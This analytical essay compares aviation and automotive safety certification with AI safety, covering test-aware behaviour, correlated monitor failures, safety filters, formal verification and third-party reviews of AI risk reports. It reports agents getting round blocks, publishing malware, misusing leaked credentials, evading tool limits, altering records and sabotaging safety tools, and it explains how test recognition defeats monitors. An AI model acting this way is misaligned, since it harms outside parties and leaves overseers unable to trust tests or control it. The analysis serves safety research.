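A brake can act when it should not, fail to act when it should, act at the wrong time, or act for the wrong length of time. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, checked commands for the same four faults for a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. Engineers using this method start with fewer than a dozen broad hazards, which they take from regulations, earlier studies and stakeholders. The planners also limited the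 flights to daylight and clear weather, with no unrelated traffic nearby. Under such restrictions, a list of hazards can be close to complete.

The list of hazards stays manageable because the network can only issue flight commands. An AI agent with a web browser can fill in any form on the internet. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that one of Anthropic's Claude models sent an invented tip to a police department through its website. Developers would be unlikely to list that hazard in advance.

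Hazard grading in cars also assumes that the system does not choose its own situations. A brake fault that arises only when towing on a mountain road gets a lower ASIL because such trips are rare. Software that plans its own routes can change how often they happen. If incidents on roads without cameras are rarely recorded, training may teach the software to favour those roads, and a situation that engineers rated as rare would become common.

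### Passing the test and behaving in service

A brake caliper cannot detect whether it is on a test track or a city street. If it performs differently in the two places, the cause is something like heat, wear or road salt, and engineers can reproduce those conditions in another test.

Software can detect a test and behave differently during it. Engineers at Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and to run their pollution controls fully only then. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but in 2015 US regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

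A system that recognises tests can defeat a statistical safety argument. Suppose a driving system misbehaves on one in 10 real trips and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, but mistakes one in 1,000 tests for real trips. It then misbehaves in one in 10 of those tests, or one in 10,000 tests overall. In 3,000 tests, testers can expect 0.3 failures, and the chance that they see none is e^(−0.3), or about 74%.

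By the usual formula, 3,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. In service, the rate is one in ten. Ten times as many tests would probably produce a failure in this particular system, but if they didn't, the result would still limit only r × q, and the testers do not know r.

Emissions law addresses this problem directly. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, EU rules treat a car as having a defeat device if its emissions or performance change when testers collect data from its engine computer, and every vehicle in the same test family then fails. EU rules also call for an indicator that shows when a vehicle has switched to a different emission strategy, and for documents that help authorities understand why emissions under some conditions exceed those in the test. A reform allowing checks on cars already on the market took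 effect in September 2020, and JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute, expects it to help prevent another such fraud.

These disclosure rules work partly because Volkswagen's engineers knew they had written software to detect emissions tests, so a company in their position would have to disclose it or lie. If training produces a system that reacts to signs of a test, nobody may know enough about the behavior to disclose it. Checks on cars in service would still work, but only after the system is on the road.

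### Gaps in the safeguards

Moisture corrodes an electrical contact at the same rate whether the backup circuit is healthy or not. This indifference is what allows engineers to multiply failure rates. Suppose one channel fails in one hour out of 100,000, and a second channel, which should catch the failure, is blind in one hour out of 100,000. The chance that both happen in the same hour is

P(first fails) × P(second is blind when the first fails)

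If the two channels are independent, the result is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 10 billion, which is a tenth of aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. If the first fails exactly when the second is blind, the second factor is nearly 1 and the result is nearly one in 100,000, about ten thousand times the limit. Even a weak correlation can push the result over the limit. If the second channel is blind on one in a hundred of the occasions when the first fails, the result is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit.

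Engineers already look for causes that could make both channels fail together, such as heavy rain. Training can also link their failures, even when the system has no hostile goal. Suppose a driving system at first follows other cars too closely once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one such case in a hundred. Training penalises the cases that the monitor records until they disappear. The system now follows too closely only once in 100,000 hours, but the monitor misses every remaining case. Engineers who multiplied the new rate by the monitor's old miss rate would expect one undetected case in 10 million hours, underestimating the true rate by a factor of 100.

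The proofs behind safety filters are more reliable because they cover every command the controller could issue, but they depend on a model of the vehicle that may be wrong. An error such as assuming a dry road matters only when the car is near its limit, which a cautious controller seldom approaches. A controller rewarded for speed may always drive as close to the limit as the filter permits, so the car will be at risk whenever the model has such an error.

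### Reaching the monitor and the records

A brake cannot change its own test report, and the neural networks in experimental aircraft can do little more to interfere with the checks on them. In the design that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues studied, the runtime assurance system is completely independent of the main controller, and a network that only outputs flight commands cannot change the monitor's limits.

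That protection comes from how engineers connect the components, and it disappears if the component can write files, send messages or run programs, as general-purpose AI agents can. Even a driving system influences the evidence about itself if its software decides which events count as incidents. People at Cruise left out of the company's early accounts that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. A system scored on recorded incidents could produce a similar omission without anyone deciding to leave something out.

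### What AI agents have done

Apart from Volkswagen's cars, most of these examples are hypothetical. The best real evidence comes from AI agents that write and run software. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

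In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious program on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the address. It tried to pay for a number with credentials for online payment services, and then looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the program, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Unlike a corroded contact, the model looked for another route when something stopped it, and it did so several times in one run.

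The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. But when Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. Anthropic also reran the episode from various points with stronger evidence that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

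Volkswagen's software behaved well when it recognised a test. Mythos 5 behaved badly in real use, which it described as a test. In both cases, testers cannot extrapolate from test results without knowing how the system distinguishes a test from real use. In Mythos 5, the task itself seems to have biased that judgement.

Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the experiment could not show what they would do if they believed it was real. Anthropic is cautious about the result for this reason. It also reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

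A configuration mistake does not explain every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In another case, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment. According to The Record, they did so by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

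Milder cases have turned up in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a token or fee that restricted access to data.
- It used URL-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

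Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring works. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed. Without those figures nobody can calculate a failure rate, which is one of the first things an aviation authority would want.

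Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. An aircraft's monitor does not have this weakness, since it measures position and speed rather than the controller's reasoning. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. An assessor would rely on accurate records, but in a separate set of case studies, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

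In the four security incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The models were also under instructions to attack something in these exercises, with the usual safeguards switched off. Even so, their single-minded pursuit of an assigned task was enough to undermine the assumptions about tests and safeguards.

### Innocuity

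Some certification experts might reply that aviation already has a place for this question. In December 2015 the FAA held a workshop that began an effort to define a small set of properties sufficient for approving any product. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum, presents the three that resulted:

- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete compared with what the stakeholders want.
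- **Correctness:** the product does what the record describes, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact.

MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had Correctness without Intent, because it met its specification but the specification did not describe what was actually wanted. For a system with its own goals, Innocuity seems to be the property an authority would need. It holds when any part of a system that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect, and an unwanted goal is one such part.

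This property is narrower than it sounds. By definition, an impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, which begins with failure conditions that somebody has identified. Holloway gives two main reasons for including the property. Companies reuse components with functions the new product does not need, and some requirements arise only from design decisions. In both cases, engineers can identify the extra item and examine it. In a neural network, the same weights can contribute to wanted and unwanted behaviour, so there may be no separate part to examine.

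According to Holloway, applicants must also state, but need not justify, the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want. For a product that learns from a reward, knowing how to express that behaviour is much of the difficulty.

*From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, summarises the results of applying the properties to learned components. One project examined a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The team could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because the data might not have been representative, but it did establish Innocuity. The study treated the component as level D, meaning that its failure would have minor effects, so we can infer little from the result about a network that flies the aircraft.

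The Overarching Properties could still make it easier to raise the question. An applicant working from a fixed list of objectives shows that it has met each one, but under the properties, according to Daw and Holloway, it must also argue that it has chosen the right objectives, and reviewers look for gaps in the argument. A reviewer could ask how the company knows that its network behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Daw and Holloway treat robustness as a requirement that a company writes down under Intent and demonstrates under Correctness, and a company could treat consistency between test and service the same way. Emissions law already has a version of that requirement. But no reviewer has to ask for it, and there is no accepted way to demonstrate that a neural network meets it.

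### Adversaries outside the component

Security engineers do assume that somebody is looking for the gaps. The aviation standard DO-326A covers deliberate, unauthorised electronic interference with an aircraft, and the car industry's ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's electronics. Under the car standard, engineers work out what an attacker might want, trace the possible routes and rate how feasible each is. They commonly base the rating on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment the attack would need.

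These standards mainly cover attacks by a person who gets in from outside, for example through a radio link, a diagnostic socket or a supplier's software. Their attack feasibility ratings become uninformative if the component itself works against the safeguards. The component has permanent access, needs no equipment and can keep trying for the vehicle's whole life. Its expertise and knowledge of the design result from its training, and perhaps nobody has measured them. Engineers would have to rate a great many attacks as feasible, which might be right but would not help them decide what to fix first.

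Isolation, the usual remedy, works against a hostile component that has no important job, such as the camera software that hackers controlled on DARPA's helicopter. But engineers can't isolate a network from the steering if its job is to steer. Such a network can do harm with commands it has permission to give, so engineers have to judge each command by its effects, as a runtime monitor does.

### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

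Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye raise the more fundamental objection that most machine learning systems cannot have goals of their own. If so, authorities are right to ignore the question for most products.

The paper starts with a verifier, a function that returns 1 if a sequence of world states is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. A system is δ-aligned if a random sequence resulting from its behaviour gets a 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper argues that this definition by itself classes too much as misaligned. If self-driving cars worked perfectly but professional drivers lost their jobs and unrest followed, the cars would count as misaligned, although any labour-saving machine could have the same effect.

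They therefore divide misalignment into two kinds. Misalignment is strategic if the system changes the world in pursuit of its reward while it is learning, and agnostic if the harm appears later, as a side effect that played no part in the learning. To separate the two, they define a "buffered environment", in effect a simulator with its own simplified states. A learner is non-strategic if it trains in this environment and its final behaviour is δ-aligned there.

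They then prove two theorems. The first is that learning from a fixed dataset is always non-strategic. A program that learns to label photographs can change the labels it assigns, but not which photograph comes next. The verifier considers only the photographs and their true labels, so its verdict is the same whatever the program has learned.

The second theorem covers reinforcement learning in a simulator. It assumes that a person who watches a simulated sequence can always tell whether it is aligned. If people watch enough random sequences and approve all of them, they can be confident that the system is δ-aligned in the simulator. The zero-failure formula again gives the number of sequences they need to watch, with human judgments replacing the record of failures. The paper finds no comparable guarantee for real-world reinforcement learning, which it calls categorically unsafe.

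The conclusion is convincing for a pedestrian detector trained on labelled pictures, because nothing in that training rewards the detector for steering events towards an outcome. But "safe" here means only free of strategic behaviour. The first proof works by hiding the program's output from the verifier, so a detector that had learned to ignore pedestrians at night would also pass.

A more serious flaw is that the definition of a non-strategic learner depends entirely on behaviour in the simulator, and the paper classes any harm outside it as a side effect or misuse. A system that recognised the simulator, behaved perfectly there and behaved differently on the road would count as non-strategic. The definition assumes that behaviour under test predicts behaviour in service, which is one of the points in dispute.

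The reassuring results mostly don't cover the AI agents of 2026. These agents first learn from text, as in the first theorem, but developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better at completing tasks, and give them tools that change what they encounter next. According to Rijo, Anthropic is now scanning the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude had internet access. The Mobileye engineers warned in 2020 about a similar combination, in which a company releases a decent product trained on data and lets it keep learning from experience. They noted that this required no scientific or technological leap.

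People can no longer watch enough of what agents do. The runs in Anthropic's security incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. To find similar cases, the company scanned 481 million transcripts, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for closer review. At ten minutes each, those would take one person about 770 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Even watching everything might not be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that makes its users happier by gradually making them less intelligent, which someone reading the conversations might never notice.

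Training can also teach a model behaviour that its developers did not intend. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do either.

By the Mobileye paper's standards, today's AI agents need more research before anyone can call them safe, while a detector that learns from labelled pictures does not raise the problem of unwanted goals. Aviation has so far followed a similar distinction. The first edition of ED-324 excludes reinforcement learning, so it matters little that the standard leaves out the question of goals. The omission would matter more under EASA's proposed guidance on reinforcement learning. ISO/PAS 8800 does not exclude reinforcement learning for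 cars, and a carmaker that trains its driving software this way has to decide for itself whether to look for unwanted goals.

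## How much carries over to general-purpose AI

AI developers have adopted structured argument, outside review and incident reporting from safety engineering with little change. Safety filters and proofs carry over only where somebody can specify the possible actions and the harms to avoid. Probability targets, such as aviation's one in a billion, have not carried over.

A general-purpose model writes, programs and operates a computer for whatever purpose its user chooses, so its developer cannot declare the conditions of use in advance the way an aircraft maker does.

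### Filters for text, robots and agents

A safety filter needs a safe set and a model of how each command changes the state. For aircraft, both come largely from physics. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft at the same altitude:

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

Anyone who knows the positions of two vehicles can check whether they are too close, but nobody has a formula for whether a paragraph is harmful. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore used a classifier in *CBF-LLM* (2024). Meta's language model Llama 3 wrote the text, and a smaller model, RoBERTa, scored it.

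A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, and the command is the next token. If h is the score, positive for acceptable text, the discrete form of the control barrier condition allows a token only if

h(text with the token) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(text so far)

where γ is between 0 and 1. If the text scores 0.6 and γ is 0.3, the next token must leave a score of at least 0.42. The filter removes tokens that fail the test, and Llama picks from the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue found that the method could steer the text towards what a user wanted with fewer interventions.

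In one respect, text is easier to control than an aircraft. Adding a token has exactly one result, so the model of the dynamics is perfect. The weakness is the safe set, because the mathematics guarantees only that RoBERTa's score stays above zero. If RoBERTa gives a politely written recipe for poison a positive score, the filter allows it.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy worked on physical hazards that are hard to express as formulas, such as a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), they trained a neural network to compress camera images into a list of numbers, z, and to predict how z changes after each movement. A classifier turns z into a margin ℓ(z), which is negative once something has gone wrong. The recoverable states then follow from looking ahead one step at a time:

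V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the highest V the robot can reach in one step}

V(z) is the smallest margin on the best path still open to the robot. If it is negative, the bag will spill whatever the robot does. While V is well above zero, the filter lets another program or a person with a remote control move the arm, and it intervenes as V approaches zero. The filter prevented spills and kept objects from toppling in simulation and on a real arm.

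Here both the safe set and the dynamics come from data. The team also had to approximate V by reinforcement learning, because nobody can calculate it exactly for so many numbers. They therefore have only experimental evidence that the filter keeps this arm safe, whereas for a simple car they could prove it. With an unfamiliar kind of bag, the predictions could be wrong without the filter detecting it.

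Pandya, Bland and colleagues applied the same approach to language-model agents in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025). Most guardrails for agents block outputs they classify as harmful, but refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for example when the agent is driving. Their guardrail predicts the outcome of an action and replaces a risky action with a safer one. In simulated driving and online commerce, it kept agents from crashing or going bankrupt while they still did their tasks well.

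Those harms are unusually easy to specify because simple arithmetic can identify them, whereas no similar calculation determines whether an email is misleading. Suppose an agent has £10,000, expects no income this week and must pay £7,000 in wages on Friday. If it spends £4,000 on stock today, it is still solvent but can no longer make Friday's payroll, like the taxiing aircraft that has not yet reached the no-entry sign but cannot stop in time.

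Developers can still filter the kinds of action they can list, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, which is useful but leaves gaps. When Claude Mythos 5 could not buy a phone number in the PyPI incident, it found another email provider. It would have done the same if a filter had blocked the payment.

### Proofs about the world

A more ambitious idea is to prove, before an AI acts, that the consequences will be acceptable. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a design for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

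- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that other people can check.

Suppose an AI plans the output of a country's power stations. Ammann suggests in *Safeguarded AI* that a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If the existing plan carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout tomorrow, the specification might let the AI's plan add no more than 1 in 100,000. Since nobody knows tomorrow's weather and demand exactly, the world model would include a range of assumptions, and the verifier would have to show that the limit holds for all of them. If the verifier succeeds, a "gatekeeper" passes the plan to the grid; otherwise, the operators keep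 the old one.

This is runtime assurance on a larger scale.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research for the government, backed the idea with £59 million and made Dalrymple the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. The work began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

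The programme has since changed a great deal. ARIA had reserved £18 million for training AI to use the programme's tools. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the competition for this money shortly before applications closed, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway and thought he would probably have chosen no winner. The money went to the tools instead.

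ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat interface, but progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might keep high-risk models from general release. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and has redirected the programme towards making society more resilient.

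In practice, the carry-over is in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to write proofs about real software and hardware. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a plan to work in eight-week sprints so that teams can adjust their goals as AI improves. The model for this work is DARPA's verified helicopter programme, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA.

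The results so far are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now testing applications with companies. The toolkit for writing and checking proofs is fully funded but unfinished. ARIA's list of the programme's achievements does not include a gatekeeper around a general-purpose model.

### Can anyone write the world model?

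Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world, and that nobody has models of biology or human behaviour good enough to rule out the worst threats from AI. The difficulty arises with ordinary tasks too. If a company asks an agent to increase its sales, a world model would have to predict how customers respond to each message, and a specification would have to define when a message misleads them.

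Supporters of the design reply that a world model needs only enough detail to bound the harm in question. They add that modelers can account for what they don't know by including many possible assumptions. AI can help write the models, while people inspect the assumptions. A monitor can then compare the model's predictions with what happens and alert people when the two differ.

This is a good answer for power grids and drug supplies, which engineers already know how to model. It is less convincing for the sales agent. If the world model allows customers to react in almost any way, the verifier can never rule out harm, so the gatekeeper will reject nearly every plan. If the model assumes more about customers, the gatekeeper will approve more plans, but its approval will be less reliable. The same trade-off arose with the car on the wet road, but engineers can measure tyre grip.

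ARIA cites the pace of AI progress as its reason for moving the programme to cybersecurity, but cybersecurity is also the area where Dickson's objection is weakest. A processor follows documented rules, so a model of how a program runs on it can be very accurate. A proof about the software that confines an agent could also hold no matter what the agent tries, but it would have to cover the configuration as well as the code, as Anthropic's four security incidents showed.

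Ammann acknowledges that some trust is still needed. As AI agents write more of the proofs, people have to examine the specifications and assumptions more carefully, because any mistake there undermines everything else. She also says that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. Finally, someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system actually in use, a problem she raises that would be familiar to any certification authority.

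### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case can include arguments and evidence that can't be expressed as a formula, which made it easier for AI developers to adopt. Britain developed much of the practice in its nuclear industry, where operators had to justify their plants to a licensing inspectorate set up after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulations extended the requirement to railway operators in 1994.

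Military aviation also adopted safety cases, but having one did not prevent a Royal Air Force Nimrod from catching fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. They produced the paperwork without seriously looking for reasons why that conclusion might be wrong.

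In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to advanced AI. A developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) used arguments of this sort to assess the risk that the company's deployed models would take harmful actions of their own, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

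Anthropic also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. It gave the reviewers an unredacted draft, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the structure of a conventional safety case. It covers models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and supported the new rating with eight claims. Several of these deal with three kinds of misalignment:

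| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The other claims depend heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine Anthropic's checks on them. If a model could do this without leaving evidence, it would not be very reassuring that Anthropic had found no severe misalignment.

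### What METR accepted

In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

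The most damaging doubt is whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a reader initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods would produce a reassuring result 90% of the time if the risk were low. If they would also produce one 60% of the time when the risk was high, a reassuring result lowers the reader's estimate only to about 7%. If they would produce one just 5% of the time when the risk was high, the estimate falls to 0.6%. These invented numbers illustrate why a long report with many tests can still be weak evidence.

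The argument that an AI model is safe because its capabilities are limited also weakens with each new model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was released. Anthropic's own evidence came partly from a small staff survey, in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

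In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Aviation has a rule that would help when safety evidence goes out of date quickly. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that a company that changes a qualified software tool must assess the effects and qualify the tool again. If only the tool's surroundings change, the company must show that the qualification still applies. Zietsman wants similar expiry conditions in the written instructions that govern AI agents, and promotes his own framework for this. The idea would suit safety cases at least as well. METR's October review appeared 14 weeks after the date the risk report covered, and Anthropic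 had released newer models by then.

### Outside reviewers and incident reports

Independent reviewers have found mistakes and said so publicly, much as they do in aviation. But the FAA can withhold a certificate if it finds the evidence inadequate, while METR can only publish its opinion.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and did not examine the company's systems themselves.

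That month Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space, and had no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This is roughly the reverse of delegation at the FAA, where the manufacturer's employees do some of the agency's work.

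Evaluators have better access, but much of the evidence is still not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

Aviation authorities judge confidential designs against published rules, so outsiders know what a certificate means. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI companies, by contrast, do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She worries that talk of auditing is premature, and that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on private judgement.

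Incident reporting has already proved useful, and preparing for an outside review can itself improve a company's records. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer, and then found a fourth incident from January.

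Still, Anthropic decided where to search and how much to publish, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board makes those decisions after an air crash in the United States. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since the start of 2026, but developers can report only the incidents they notice.

### Why there is no one-in-a-billion target

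The authority that set Concorde's target started from an accident rate and divided the risk among a plausible number of failures. Nobody has either figure for a catastrophe caused by AI.

It is easier to collect enough usage data for a chatbot than for an aircraft. A chatbot that has 500 million conversations a day reaches three billion in six days. If no failures occur, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in a billion conversations. This works only if someone would recognise every failure, the model stays the same, and its failures do not depend on whether it detects signs of being checked. The method also suits small, frequent harms better than catastrophes, because a company cannot wait for a few catastrophes before estimating how often they happen.

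According to Cotra, researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. A world model of the kind ARIA wants could produce a probability, but that probability would be reliable only if the world model left out nothing important.

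Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an opportunity for an incident. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents, or one per 120 million transcripts. In its first search, which covered only exercises where Claude might have had internet access, it found three in 141,000, or one in 47,000. The second rate is more than 2,500 times the first, and an even narrower definition of opportunity would raise it further. Aviation has long used flight hours as its measure, but a model's hours are harder to compare, because an hour spent correcting spelling is less dangerous than an hour with internet access and instructions to break into a computer.

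## What safety-motivated research adds where industry already pays

Companies already pay for much of the research on keeping machines within fixed limits, so people who fund or do AI safety research need to know what would have happened without their work. A grant might produce an excellent safety filter and still achieve little if a manufacturer would have developed the same filter a year later.

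The value of extra research is roughly

value = T × Y × s − D

T is how many years sooner the extra work produces a result. Y is the value of having the result for one year if all of it applied to the problem the funder cares about, in this case keeping control of general-purpose AI, and s is the share of the result that does apply to that problem. D is the value of any industry work that the grant displaces, for example when a company cancels its own project and waits for a free result.

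### Two invented grants

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. All the numbers here are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

The first project would build an aircraft safety filter that copes better with errors in its model of the aircraft. Industry would build the same filter a year later. Having it a year earlier would be worth 100 if it worked fully on AI agents, but only 5% of that value carries over, because engineers can express few of an agent's possible harms as limits on position or speed. One manufacturer drops a project worth 2.

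1 × 100 × 0.05 − 2 = 3

The second project would look for a way to detect hidden goals in a neural network. No certifier requests such a method, so no manufacturer is working on one, and it would otherwise arrive eight years later. It would work on half the systems that matter. The project has only a 10% chance of success, so the expected value is a tenth of what success would bring:

0.1 × 8 × 100 × 0.5 = 40

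The second project is worth 13 times as much as the first, although it will probably fail. The filter would be the better choice only if the second project's chance of success were below 0.75%.

Other changes matter more. If half of the filter research carried over, the first grant would be worth 48 and would beat the second. If AI developers were about to find the detection method themselves, so that the grant brought it forward by only one year, the second grant would be worth 5, slightly more than the first. People who disagree about which project to fund therefore mostly disagree about T and s.

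The formula also gives every year equal weight. Suppose the detection method would arrive in 2029 with the grant and in 2037 without it. If the systems it is meant for do their worst damage in 2028, the method would arrive too late to prevent that damage even with the grant.

D can even be negative, because a grant can prompt companies to do more. For example, any manufacturer could build on the comparison of runtime assurance that NASA and the FAA funded. Industry can also spend heavily on a field and still leave some of the research undone.

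### Will companies do the work anyway?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave an influential argument for leaving some safety work to companies. In a 2020 overview, Critch scored ten research areas on how much they help "existential safety", which means preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. Robustness to changed conditions, which a detector needs if it is trained on summer pictures and used in winter, got 1 out of 10. Critch scored the area's neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and expected it to fall to 1 by 2030. Companies have a strong reason to pay for this research because they cannot sell AI products that fail outside the laboratory.

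Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, but the forecast looks accurate so far. EASA now asks for evidence of robustness and has managed a publicly funded project on how to provide it. Carmakers have a specification that covers AI errors.

A well-funded field can still fail to solve its problem. In a 2022 guide to reducing existential risk, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author gave adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes) their highest rating for importance and their lowest for neglect. They noted that Tesla had not solved robustness despite having petabytes of driving data. They also expected developers to train AI systems against scores from other AI systems that stand in for human values, so a system that found a flaw in its scorer could get high marks for bad behaviour. If they are right, robustness helps with alignment directly, and s is larger than Critch's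 score suggests. But an extra researcher would probably still make more difference in a field such as "power-averseness" (training models not to acquire more power than they need). Hendrycks and his co-author knew of only a handful of people working on that.

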